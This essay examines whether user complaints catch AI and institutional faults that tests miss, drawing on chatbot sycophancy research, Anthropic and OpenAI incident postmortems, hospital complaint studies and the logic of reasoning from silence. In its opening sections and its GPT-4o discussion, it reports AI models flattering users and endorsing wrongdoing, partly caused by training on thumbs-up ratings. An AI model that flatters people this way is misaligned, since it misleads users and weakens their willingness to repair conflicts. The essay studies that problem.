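In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied chatbots that flatter people who ask for advice. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, more than 11,500 questions and statements. Some were ordinary requests for advice. Others described something harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. A further 2,000 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed what the person had done 49% more often than humans did. They sided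 with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read an answer that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter or to criticise. The researchers assigned participants to the two conditions at random.

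People who received flattery rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

Yet people preferred the flattery. They rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. Many called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the answer came from a person and half that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected them just as much.

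These results have limits. Apart from the letters, the experiments measured what people said they would do. The researchers also compared flattery only with criticism, because participants tended to take neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. According to the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

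That last objection matters less than it seems to, because people were assigned at random to be flattered or not, so on average the two groups should have been equally at fault in their conflicts. The flattered group still came away surer of themselves and happier with the advice. Their higher ratings had nothing to do with whether the advice was sound. A company that trains a model to earn high ratings can therefore end up training it to flatter, a danger that became public when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

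### Whether satisfied patients are healthier

Medicine has a longer record of comparing approval with benefit, because hospitals survey their patients and also record which of them die. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national American survey that asked nearly 52,000 adults how well their doctors listened and explained things, and how they rated their care overall. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter were more likely to be admitted to hospital and spent about 9% more on both health care overall and prescription drugs. They were also 26% more likely to die during the follow-up period, after the researchers adjusted for age, illness and other differences.

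One explanation for the link between satisfaction and death is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. But the study didn't randomize patients, so frailty could also explain the link. Frail people may see their doctors more often and grow fond of them, and the study couldn't fully adjust for frailty because a survey can't record every sign of it. So the study is weak evidence that satisfaction causes deaths, but it is still a good reason not to base doctors' pay on ratings alone.

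That result is also unusual. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that places and patients with better reported experience usually had safer and more effective care, across many diseases and kinds of treatment. These were mostly correlations too, and in some of the studies patients reported their own health, so a cheerful person could give high ratings to both their care and their health. Even so, one study with a surprising result shouldn't outweigh a review of dozens.

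Both findings may be right. Patients can see whether a nurse explained how to take a medicine, and those who understood the explanation are more likely to take it correctly. But they can't see whether a prescription was necessary. For example, being given an antibiotic for a cold feels like good care, but the drug doesn't treat the cold. Ratings should therefore track benefit fairly well when patients can see good care, and poorly when pleasing them and helping them require different things. Flattering advice falls in the second case, because it pleases people by sparing them what they may need to hear.

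### Who chooses what to measure

Defenders of reports can fairly reply that someone has to choose which outcomes to count, and that this is often the institution being judged, as when a benefits office measures waiting time only from the day a file is complete.

METR has had the same difficulty, though it has no obvious reason to prefer a flattering number. Its first trial measured how long jobs took. Its 2026 survey also asked workers how much more valuable their work had become. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both figures may be inflated. But a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of days, even though her project hardly needed one, and a company that measured only speed would count that as a large gain. METR also learned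 what was wrong with its second trial largely from the participants, who told it which jobs they were keeping out of the trial. Judged by the times alone, it would have looked like an ordinary trial with a modest result.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a private firm, raised a similar objection to the Toyota investigation. It said NASA had studied only how the electronics could open the throttle without the driver's input and without recording a fault code, so complaints that didn't fit this description fell outside the study. The firm also thought the investigators were not independent, because they worked under an agency that had already cleared Toyota's electronics. These are fair criticisms of how far NASA's result extends, but they don't explain why the data recorders showed drivers who weren't braking.

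The drivers' reports had value even though most of the drivers were probably wrong about the cause. They were right that a car had lurched forward when they wanted it to stop, and their reports helped to show that ordinary people confuse the brake and the accelerator often enough to cause serious crashes. An investigator who counts only electronic faults will find none in the low-speed crashes and end the investigation. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) announced research into whether better placement and design of the pedals would make drivers less likely to confuse them. It also planned a rule to make the brake take priority over the accelerator.

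Reports can therefore show that an institution is measuring the wrong thing, but they don't supply the right measurement. If claimants object that the benefits office starts its clock too late, the auditor should take a random sample of files and count from the date of application. If the new count showed waits of six weeks, it would confirm the complaint. If it showed that nearly everyone was paid within ten days of applying, the auditor should accept the count and then find out what went wrong for the few who complained.

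## Do reports find failures that internal checks miss?

People who put measured outcomes first tend to think a report is redundant if a good test would have caught the fault it describes. For example, a benefits office that checks a random sample of files every month to find out how long claimants wait would seem to have little need for letters from them. People who rely on reports answer that tests catch only the failures somebody thought to test for.

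The most useful evidence comes from cases where an institution ran tests and received complaints at the same time, and later worked out what had gone wrong. AI companies have published several such cases, because they test their models constantly and their users complain in public.

### Three faults in August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic received a growing number of complaints about the quality of its Claude models' answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

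On 5 August the company began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up to handle much longer texts. On 25 August a bad setting on other servers started to corrupt answers, so that someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the reply. At about the same time, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word. The new code triggered a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and the bug sometimes removed the most likely word from the choices. The engineers had just removed a workaround from the previous December that had been hiding this bug, because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

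On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the routing fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Users started complaining early in August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The complaints also contradicted each other. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up messages sent there too, so some users had severe problems while others noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect the increase with the traffic change made that day.

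Anthropic's evaluations had not shown the decline. The company gives several reasons, including that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

The complaints prompted the investigation, but engineers had to find the causes. Reports did help directly with an older model, Claude Opus 3. Engineers reverted the faulty word-choosing code for a different model, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same bug and reverted the code there eight days later.

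### Why a test can miss what many people notice

A test made of questions has sampling error, as an opinion poll does. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 80% right on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. An unchanged model's score could easily differ by a point or two from one set of questions to another.

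A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about eight of the 1,000 questions. The model would get about a fifth of those wrong anyway, so even if the fault spoiled all the other answers, the score would fall by only 0.64 points on average, which is less than one standard error. Engineers would need about 15,600 questions for that fall to equal two standard errors, even if they knew the model's normal score exactly. If the fault spoiled only one in ten of the answers that would have been right, they would need a hundred times as many questions.

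The same test might have missed the problem even in its worst hour. If 160 of the 1,000 questions had gone to the wrong servers, and that had spoiled one in ten of the right answers to those questions, the score would have fallen by about 1.3 points, or roughly one standard error. Asking the same questions every time removes some of this noise, but the model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

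Making a test bigger doesn't help if its questions never pass through the broken part of the system. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, to catch problems such as the traffic error.

The same fault can be obvious to an individual user. If a service handles a million requests a day, 0.8% is 8,000 requests. When the bad answers cluster, one programmer may get them all afternoon while the average across all users barely changes. A working model would almost never put a Thai word in an English answer, so a single screenshot of one has a high likelihood ratio, like the rare limb defects that exposed thalidomide. A message that Claude "seems worse today" has a ratio close to one, because people write such messages about every model on most days.

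Users are well placed to notice a fault that is rare overall but severe or bizarre for the people it affects. Tests should be better at catching a small decline in quality that affects everyone equally, because a user who asks thirty questions in a week would have trouble noticing one extra wrong answer.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Anthropic had to investigate again the following spring, and this time the faults were in its own product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

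| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Cleared Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, then wrongly kept clearing it at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| Told Claude to keep its messages short | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

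The company began looking into complaints in early March. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems.

The clearing bug had got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find. One, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

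Anthropic described sessions left idle for over an hour as a "corner case". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after the company's, the developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he did more prompting in them than in fresh ones. Testers can only cover the situations they expect to be common, and they can learn from users' reports when they guessed wrong.

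The same bug probably also caused a seemingly unrelated set of complaints, that people were using up their allowances too fast. In August, three faults had produced what looked like one general decline. So an investigator can't tell how many faults there are by sorting complaints into topics.

The lower reasoning setting was a different kind of failure. Anthropic's tests had correctly measured slightly less intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company decided the trade was worth making. Users told it they would rather have the intelligence. More accurate tests would not have prevented this mistake, because the company was wrong about what its customers wanted.

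The instruction to be brief is the best evidence for people who favour tests. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but during the investigation engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a drop of 3%. They withdrew the instruction at once. A better test could have caught the fault before release, and Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every such change, but in this case engineers ran the better test because people had complained.

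Anthropic said that users who sent feedback through the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" ultimately made the fixes possible. Engineers can run such examples themselves, just as anyone could test GM's ignition switch with a knee and a key ring. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her audit, but that the symptoms closely match the causes the company found.

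Users could only guess at Anthropic's motives, like the claimant who thought the benefits office was deliberately delaying claims to save money. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save money and was using waiting times as an excuse.

### Ratings and unease before the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o provides evidence for both sides, because the company had several kinds of report about it and they disagreed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which made the model more likely to give answers that people approved of. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

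Its automated tests generally looked good before the launch, though none of the tests it required for launch measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talk to each model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named flattery.

OpenAI gave more weight to the tests and the trial users' responses, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Over the next two days, it monitored how people used the update and what they said about it. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday.

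People who distrust reports and people who trust them can both cite this case. The thumbs-up clicks were reports, in enormous numbers, and they helped to cause the fault, which is unsurprising given how much people like flattery. But the testers' unease was also a report, and the testers were right.

The clicks differed from the testers' unease because the testers had seen more of the model's behavior. A click records whether somebody liked one answer. Praise that would seem absurd the twentieth time can be pleasant the first time, and a person judging a single answer can't know that the model praises everyone. The testers had seen many answers and knew how earlier versions behaved. They could also report that something bothered them even if it wasn't covered by a question on a form.

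The testers are easy to overrate in hindsight, though. If some expert feels uneasy before every launch, that unease doesn't help decide which launches to stop. To know how much weight these testers deserved, OpenAI would have to count how often they had felt the same way about updates that turned out well. The company has decided to let such concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good, which will hold back good updates if most of the concerns are unfounded.

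### What hospital staff seldom see

Hospitals have far more experience of comparing complaints with their own checks. Besides letters from patients, they have incident forms, inspections, surveys and death rates. Gillespie and Reader (2018, *The Milbank Quarterly*) analysed 1,110 complaints from across England to find out what the letters add to these other sources.

They used their own coding scheme, which sorts each problem into one of seven categories, such as safety, listening and respect for patients' rights, and grades how serious it is. The complaints contained 2,074 problems, an average of 1.87 per complaint. About a third were clinical, a third concerned management and a third concerned relationships between staff and patients. In 23% of them, the patient or family described major or catastrophic harm.

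Many of the problems patients reported arose where staff were unlikely to see them, with nearly a third occurring during admission or after discharge, according to LSE's *Patient complaints reveal quality and safety 'blind spots' in healthcare delivery* (2018). A ward nurse has no reason to know that a clinic cancelled a patient's appointment, or that nobody called him after he went home. The patient is often the only person present throughout. Complaints also revealed failures made up of many small problems in different departments, none of which would seem serious enough to report by itself.

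More than a third of the problems were omissions, usually by staff. These are hard for a hospital to detect because people rarely notice or take responsibility for what hasn't happened. Incident forms are for recording what occurred, so a nurse who never came to a patient has nothing to write down. Patients and their families often make up for omissions themselves, by chasing an appointment or washing a relative on the ward. If they succeed, the hospital may have no injury to count.

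*An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* used the same scheme and found similar weak points. The Irish and British health services are structured alike, so this extends the English result only modestly.

The main weakness of this research is that it takes complaints at face value. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practice, acknowledges that investigators don't uphold many complaints, but says this doesn't matter because the fact that a patient felt the need to complain is relevant to improving care. That is reasonable if a hospital wants to know where patients feel lost or ignored, but it's a weak defence of the 23% figure, which is the share of problems that complainants described as seriously harmful. An investigator might find a different share.

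Some evidence suggests that serious complaints track real harm. An LSE blog post reports that, in an analysis of complaints from 59 hospitals, complaints of harm or severe clinical problems were strongly associated with the hospitals' death rates. This also suggests that death rates already reveal part of what complaints do. The case for reading complaints is strongest for cancelled appointments, neglect and other failures that seldom result in death.

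According to a summary by AHRQ, the American agency for research on health care quality, a review of studies found that patient complaints often raise concerns that standard incident reporting misses. To measure how often, a researcher could match each complaint to the incident forms for the same patient and count the confirmed problems that appear only in the complaint.

### Two warnings at Mid Staffordshire

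At the main hospital in Stafford, complaints and death rates both pointed to poor care, but managers explained them away. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) reports that a published guide gave the trust that ran the hospital a standardised mortality ratio of 127 for 2005/06. This means there were 27% more deaths than expected given the patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics.

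The trust set up a group to look into this, but the group focused much of its effort on whether bad coding was to blame. Coding means classifying each patient's illness and treatment for the records, and errors can make patients look healthier than they were, so their deaths seem more surprising. Checking this was sensible because the trust's coding had in fact been poor. In a later inquiry, the barrister Robert Francis worried that hospitals around the country were coding in different ways (Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010)).

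But the ratio stayed high. For adults admitted as emergencies, it was between 127 and 145 in each of the three years the Healthcare Commission examined, and the commission estimated a less than 5% probability that this was due to chance. The commission received 11 alerts about deaths at the trust, covering many conditions.

When the commission announced its investigation, 103 patients and relatives contacted it, and 99 of them criticised the hospital. They described unanswered call bells, missed doses of medicine and patients left for hours in soiled sheets. The commission recognised that these people were not a representative sample, and any large hospital probably has that many unhappy families.

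Bad coding could have raised the hospital's mortality ratio to 127, and unhappy families could have exaggerated complaints about problems such as unanswered call bells, but neither explanation accounts for both the ratio and the complaints. To dismiss both, a manager would have had to believe that two unrelated problems had happened to coincide, when poor care alone would account for all the evidence. The complaints also described what was going wrong, which the ratio could not show.

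Investigators then confirmed much of it. Receptionists with no clinical training were making the first assessment of patients in the emergency department because there were too few nurses. The investigators also found at least one unsatisfactory element of care in many of the 30 sets of case notes they reviewed from patients who had died.

One of the hospital's own measures had made things worse. Doctors were under pressure to see and move every emergency patient within four hours, and staff sometimes met this target by moving patients to an area where nobody was assigned to monitor them.

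Francis later chaired a public inquiry into why the many bodies overseeing the hospital hadn't acted. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) concluded that the truth came out partly through the death rates but mainly through persistent complaints from a group of patients and relatives. The Independent's *The Francis report* adds that senior managers denied that either was significant.

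The excess deaths at Stafford had been in the data since 2003, but the trust began monitoring clinical outcomes only after the published guide embarrassed it in 2007. The case is therefore weak evidence that only patients could have detected the problem. It is better evidence that complaints help people interpret a worrying number and make it harder to blame on clerical error.

### When complaints are wrong, or partly wrong

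In the spring and summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. A popular theory was that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. In July, a paper seemed to prove the users right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version was much worse at saying whether a number was prime.

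Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither version did the task well. They also noted that the paper marked the June version's code as a failure if it had extra text around it, without checking whether the code was correct. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper did not show a loss of ability.

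Chen and colleagues revised the paper to include 500 composite numbers, and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Whether this answers the objection depends on which composites they chose. They drew them at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A person who called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would get every prime and about 67% of the composites right, for a score of about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors to prevent this kind of shortcut.

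This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the shortcut in March. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. But a score of 84% on that test is weak evidence that GPT-4 was good at arithmetic, so the later drop gives little reason to think it lost that skill.

The users may still have been right about their own experience. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 worked through the problem in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it ignored the request and its answers averaged about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result. They noted that people develop habits and prompts that suit a particular model, and that these can stop working when its behaviour changes, which feels much like a decline. They also mentioned the sceptics' preferred explanation, that people notice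 more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it.

Whether the 2023 complaints about GPT-4 were a false alarm depends on which claim one checks. Some people were probably right that their prompts had stopped working. There was no good evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, and the paper provided none that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told *Scientific American* for its article "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time" that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

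A wave of complaints in 2025 is just as hard to classify. Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, said it had performed badly since around the launch of a new model in September. OpenAI's own use and its main product figures showed no sign of this, but the company assigned a team of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. In its report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team said it had found no conclusive large fault.

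OpenAI's investigation found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the model became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly. A bug that made it switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained that tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's servers were responding faster than before, but in some sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits. The users' complaints and OpenAI's measurements could both be accurate, because users were timing whole tasks and OpenAI was timing server responses.

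The team had also missed a fault described in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a self-published account by the Codex user johnzfitch. Since a release on 1 October, Codex had been silently deleting settings that some people's programs needed to find fast mathematical software, so the programs fell back on slow versions. One test took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The user sent OpenAI a way to reproduce the fault on 8 January 2026, and the company accepted a fix the next day. The fault affected only people with particular setups, so it can't explain all the complaints. But it does show that failing to find a large problem is a poor reason to permanently dismiss a complaint as a false alarm.

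### The record that would settle the hit rate

These cases can't show how often waves of complaints turn out to be right, because a company has much more reason to write a long account when it finds and fixes a fault than to announce that it looked into complaints and found nothing. The Codex report is unusual in this respect.

Selective publication can make complaints look much more reliable than they are. Suppose there are 40 waves of complaints in a year and a real fault lies behind 10 of them. If companies publish accounts of eight of those 10 and two of the other 30, a reader will see 10 cases and conclude that complaints are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

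Most waves of complaints never get a published explanation. In 2026, several people described the same decline in a thread on OpenAI's forum called *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*. In another thread, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a user wrote that each new model has a "honeymoon phase" and then slowly gets worse. People would write this if OpenAI degraded its models after each launch, but also if they gradually discovered the limits of a model that never changed.

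Published cases also underrepresent the faults that tests catch before release, because users never encounter those faults and nobody writes postmortems about them.

A fair record would have to include every wave of complaints from its start, before anyone knew the cause. Someone would need to define a wave in advance, for instance as a week with twice the usual number of complaints about quality, and record what people described and what the company's tests showed at the time. Independent daily measurements would help. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt at this, a dataset of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, asked repeatedly so that researchers could see when the answers changed.

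After a fixed period, an outside reviewer would decide whether a fault explained the complaints, and would reopen the case if someone later found one, as happened with Codex. For each confirmed fault, the record should also give the dates of the first test that detected it and the first usable report. If tests nearly always came first, reports would be redundant for that system.

The reviewers would also have to investigate some weeks without a wave of complaints, and search just as hard, because a team that spends a week searching a complicated system will probably find a few small faults whether or not anybody has complained. If reviewers found a fault that seemed to explain the complaints in 60% of the weeks with a wave, and an equally serious fault in 50% of the other weeks, the complaints would have been little help in deciding when to look.

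## What does an absence of complaints show?

Reviewers who checked the weeks without complaints might find faults that nobody had reported. Few institutions check, because their managers take an absence of complaints as good news. The head of a benefits office may say, for example, that if claimants were really waiting six weeks, somebody would have told the office by now.

### When silence is evidence

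Everyone argues from a lack of evidence, and often rightly, though people often treat it as a fallacy. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg titled a 2011 chapter on this kind of reasoning *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account of when it works, and list his five conditions. The hearer must rely on some source for such news. The source must be likely to find out the fact and pass it on, which Goldberg calls coverage. It must have had enough time to do so. It must not have reported the fact, and the hearer must have been in a position to notice if it had.

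An article in the Illinois Times gives one case where this reasoning works and one where it fails. A fan who has heard nothing about her team trading its star player can fairly conclude that the team hasn't traded him yet. But when the article's author told a friend that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, the friend denied it because he thought he would have heard about it. Sports reporters cover every trade, but the fall in poverty had received little news coverage, so the friend met the silence condition but not the coverage condition.

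The benefits manager relies on claimants to report delays, so they must notice the delay, know where to complain and think it worth doing. Someone who applied four weeks ago can't yet complain of a six-week wait, so there is always a period after a new fault appears when nobody complains. The complaint also has to reach the manager. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss a further requirement, proposed by Axel Gelfert, that information must spread beyond the people who first receive it. For example, America's car safety regulator had the first letters about GM's ignition switch, but its contractors had filed one of them under headlight switches.

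For an absence of complaints to be evidence that a system works, the manager must also have looked for complaints. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives the example of a man who sees no bear tracks in the snow around his cabin. This is evidence that no bear came, unless he never went outside or is staying with a friend who covers up bear tracks. In either case, he would see no tracks whether or not a bear had visited. An office that closes its complaints line, or whose branch staff throw letters away, is in the same position.

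These conditions are easy to forget because the reasoning "we would have heard" ends arguments so quickly. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) describes it as a way to justify dismissing surprising claims with very little exchange of reasons. A manager who reasons this way has usually not asked how a complaint would have reached them.

### How much silence proves

Suppose a fault has harmed *n* people, and each of them reports it with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it is:

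P(silence) = (1 − r)ⁿ

If a fault harms 200 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 82%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence counts as evidence against the fault. If we assume for simplicity that an office without the fault would never receive complaints of this kind, silence is 0.13 times as likely with the fault as without it in the first case, and 0.82 times as likely in the second.

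| Chance that each harmed person reports | Chance that all 200 stay silent | Chance of the fault after silence, if it was 5% before | The same, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 4.1% | 45% |

In the top row, an auditor who initially thought the fault was as likely as not can be fairly confident that it is absent, but in the bottom row she has learned almost nothing. The complaint log is empty in both cases, and the manager's report to the board would also be the same.

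The formula also shows that a large failure can go unreported. If each person harmed has a 1% chance of reporting a fault, it has to harm about 300 people before the chance of receiving no reports falls to 5%. If the chance of reporting is 0.1%, it has to harm about 3,000.

Silence is even weaker evidence than these figures suggest if the same thing keeps everyone quiet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that claimants have heard a rumour that complaining delays their payments, in which case none of them will write. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance of writing. The average is still 1%, but the chance of silence from 200 people rises from 13% to 51%. Adding more claimants can never bring it below 50%, because the rumour would silence them too.

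People seem to weigh silence sensibly when they can see the circumstances. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 British participants to read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants generally took this as a sign that the answer was unwelcome. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, than when he was a junior member, and when he was in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist stopped him in the street. But participants could tell from the dialogues what the politician knew and what he risked by lying. A manager looking at an empty complaint log doesn't know this about the claimants who didn't write.

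### Where reports disappear

*r* is the result of several steps, and a person may stop at any of them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat gave the standard account of these steps in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), an article about how injuries turn into legal disputes. The first step is naming, when someone recognises that an experience has harmed her. The second is blaming, when she holds somebody else responsible and thinks that something could be done. The third is claiming, when she tells those responsible and asks for a remedy. Felstiner and his colleagues thought that most injuries drop out of this process early, before any court or complaints office could know of them.

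Their example of naming is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis could become an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only once they saw this as a problem. Naming is also the hardest step to study, because a researcher who asks shipyard workers about their breathing may cause them to notice it, which changes what she is trying to measure.

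Professionals also fail to notice harm. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey in which 55 of 132 health workers had never reported a drug reaction. Of those 55, 78% said they would have reported one if they had ever suspected one. They may overestimate how reliably they would report, since only 51% of colleagues who had filed at least one report said they always reported suspected reactions.

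A person can notice a harm without knowing that a system was involved. If a program ranks a job applicant near the bottom because of a gap in her employment, she gets the same polite rejection as everyone else who was turned down. She knows that she didn't get the job, but not that software made the choice or marked her down for the gap. Felstiner and colleagues distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather. The applicant may think of the job market as people think of the weather, which leaves her no one to complain to.

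Others know who hurt them but lack the words to say how. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes Carmita Wood, who worked in a physics department at Cornell in the 1970s. A professor repeatedly groped her and pressed himself against her. The stress made her ill, and she resigned after the university failed to transfer her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She was ashamed, and the term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so she gave "personal reasons". The office refused her claim. Wood and other women later discussed what had happened to them and chose that term for it.

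Fricker uses the term hermeneutical injustice for cases where an important part of someone's experience is hard to understand or explain because people like her have had too little part in making the concepts everyone uses. Testimonial injustice is a separate problem that affects people who do manage to say what happened. Wood's form recorded that she had left her job for personal reasons. Anyone who later used such forms to find out how often women left because of harassment would have counted hers as a departure without harassment.

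People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how police had strip-searched her over a traffic offence, and how she had won damages. Hundreds of women then phoned the station with similar stories. The programme had turned their shame into outrage. Before the broadcast, a police chief could have pointed to how few women had complained. Felstiner and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that Americans' admiration for self-reliance makes them reluctant to admit that anyone has got the better of them.

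Fear stops some people from complaining even when they are sure what happened and who did it. Edward Daffarn said his landlord at Grenfell Tower treated him as a troublemaker. A tenant who sees that happen to a neighbour has good reason to keep her own concerns to herself. Claimants, prisoners and care home residents have more to fear than most, because the people they would complain about control their money, safety or daily care.

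People may not report a problem because they don't know they can, or because they expect nothing to come of it. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. The most common reason was ignorance, which included not recognising the reaction and not knowing that patients could report it. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave reasons of this kind, depending on the study. Some patients thought that only safe drugs reach the market, said that reporting took too long, or had heard nothing back about earlier reports. In the three studies that found a link with education, better educated people were more likely to report. An absence of complaints may therefore be weaker evidence that less educated people have had no problems.

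Finally, a person may make a report but leave out the part that matters. In a 2011 article, *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, the philosopher Kristie Dotson called this testimonial smothering. A speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks her audience can understand. According to Dotson, this happens when saying more would be risky and the audience has shown that a harmful kind of ignorance keeps it from understanding. In one of her examples, a white woman in a library asked Cassandra Byers Harvin, a Black writer, about her research. Harvin said that it was about raising Black sons in America. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, and Harvin pretended that she had to get back to work.

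Smothering is harder to detect than silence because it still leaves a complaint in the log. A claimant who thinks an official mocked her accent may write only that the counter was slow. The office then shortens its queues and considers the complaint resolved. The formerly enslaved people who praised their masters to white interviewers may have held back in a similar way.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose that half the people who reach each of the first six steps get past it: they notice the harm, learn that the system caused it, find words for it, don't blame themselves, aren't too afraid and think a complaint might help. Only one in 64, or 1.6%, will report. If the office then persuades every claimant that complaints get results, the figure doubles to 3.1%, but 97% of those harmed still don't report.

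This is why Felstiner and colleagues were wary of reforms that make going to court cheaper. These reforms help people who have already recognised an injury and blamed somebody for it. If poor people are less likely to get that far, cheaper courts may even widen the gap between them and everyone else. A simpler complaint form could have the same effect.

### How many reports go missing

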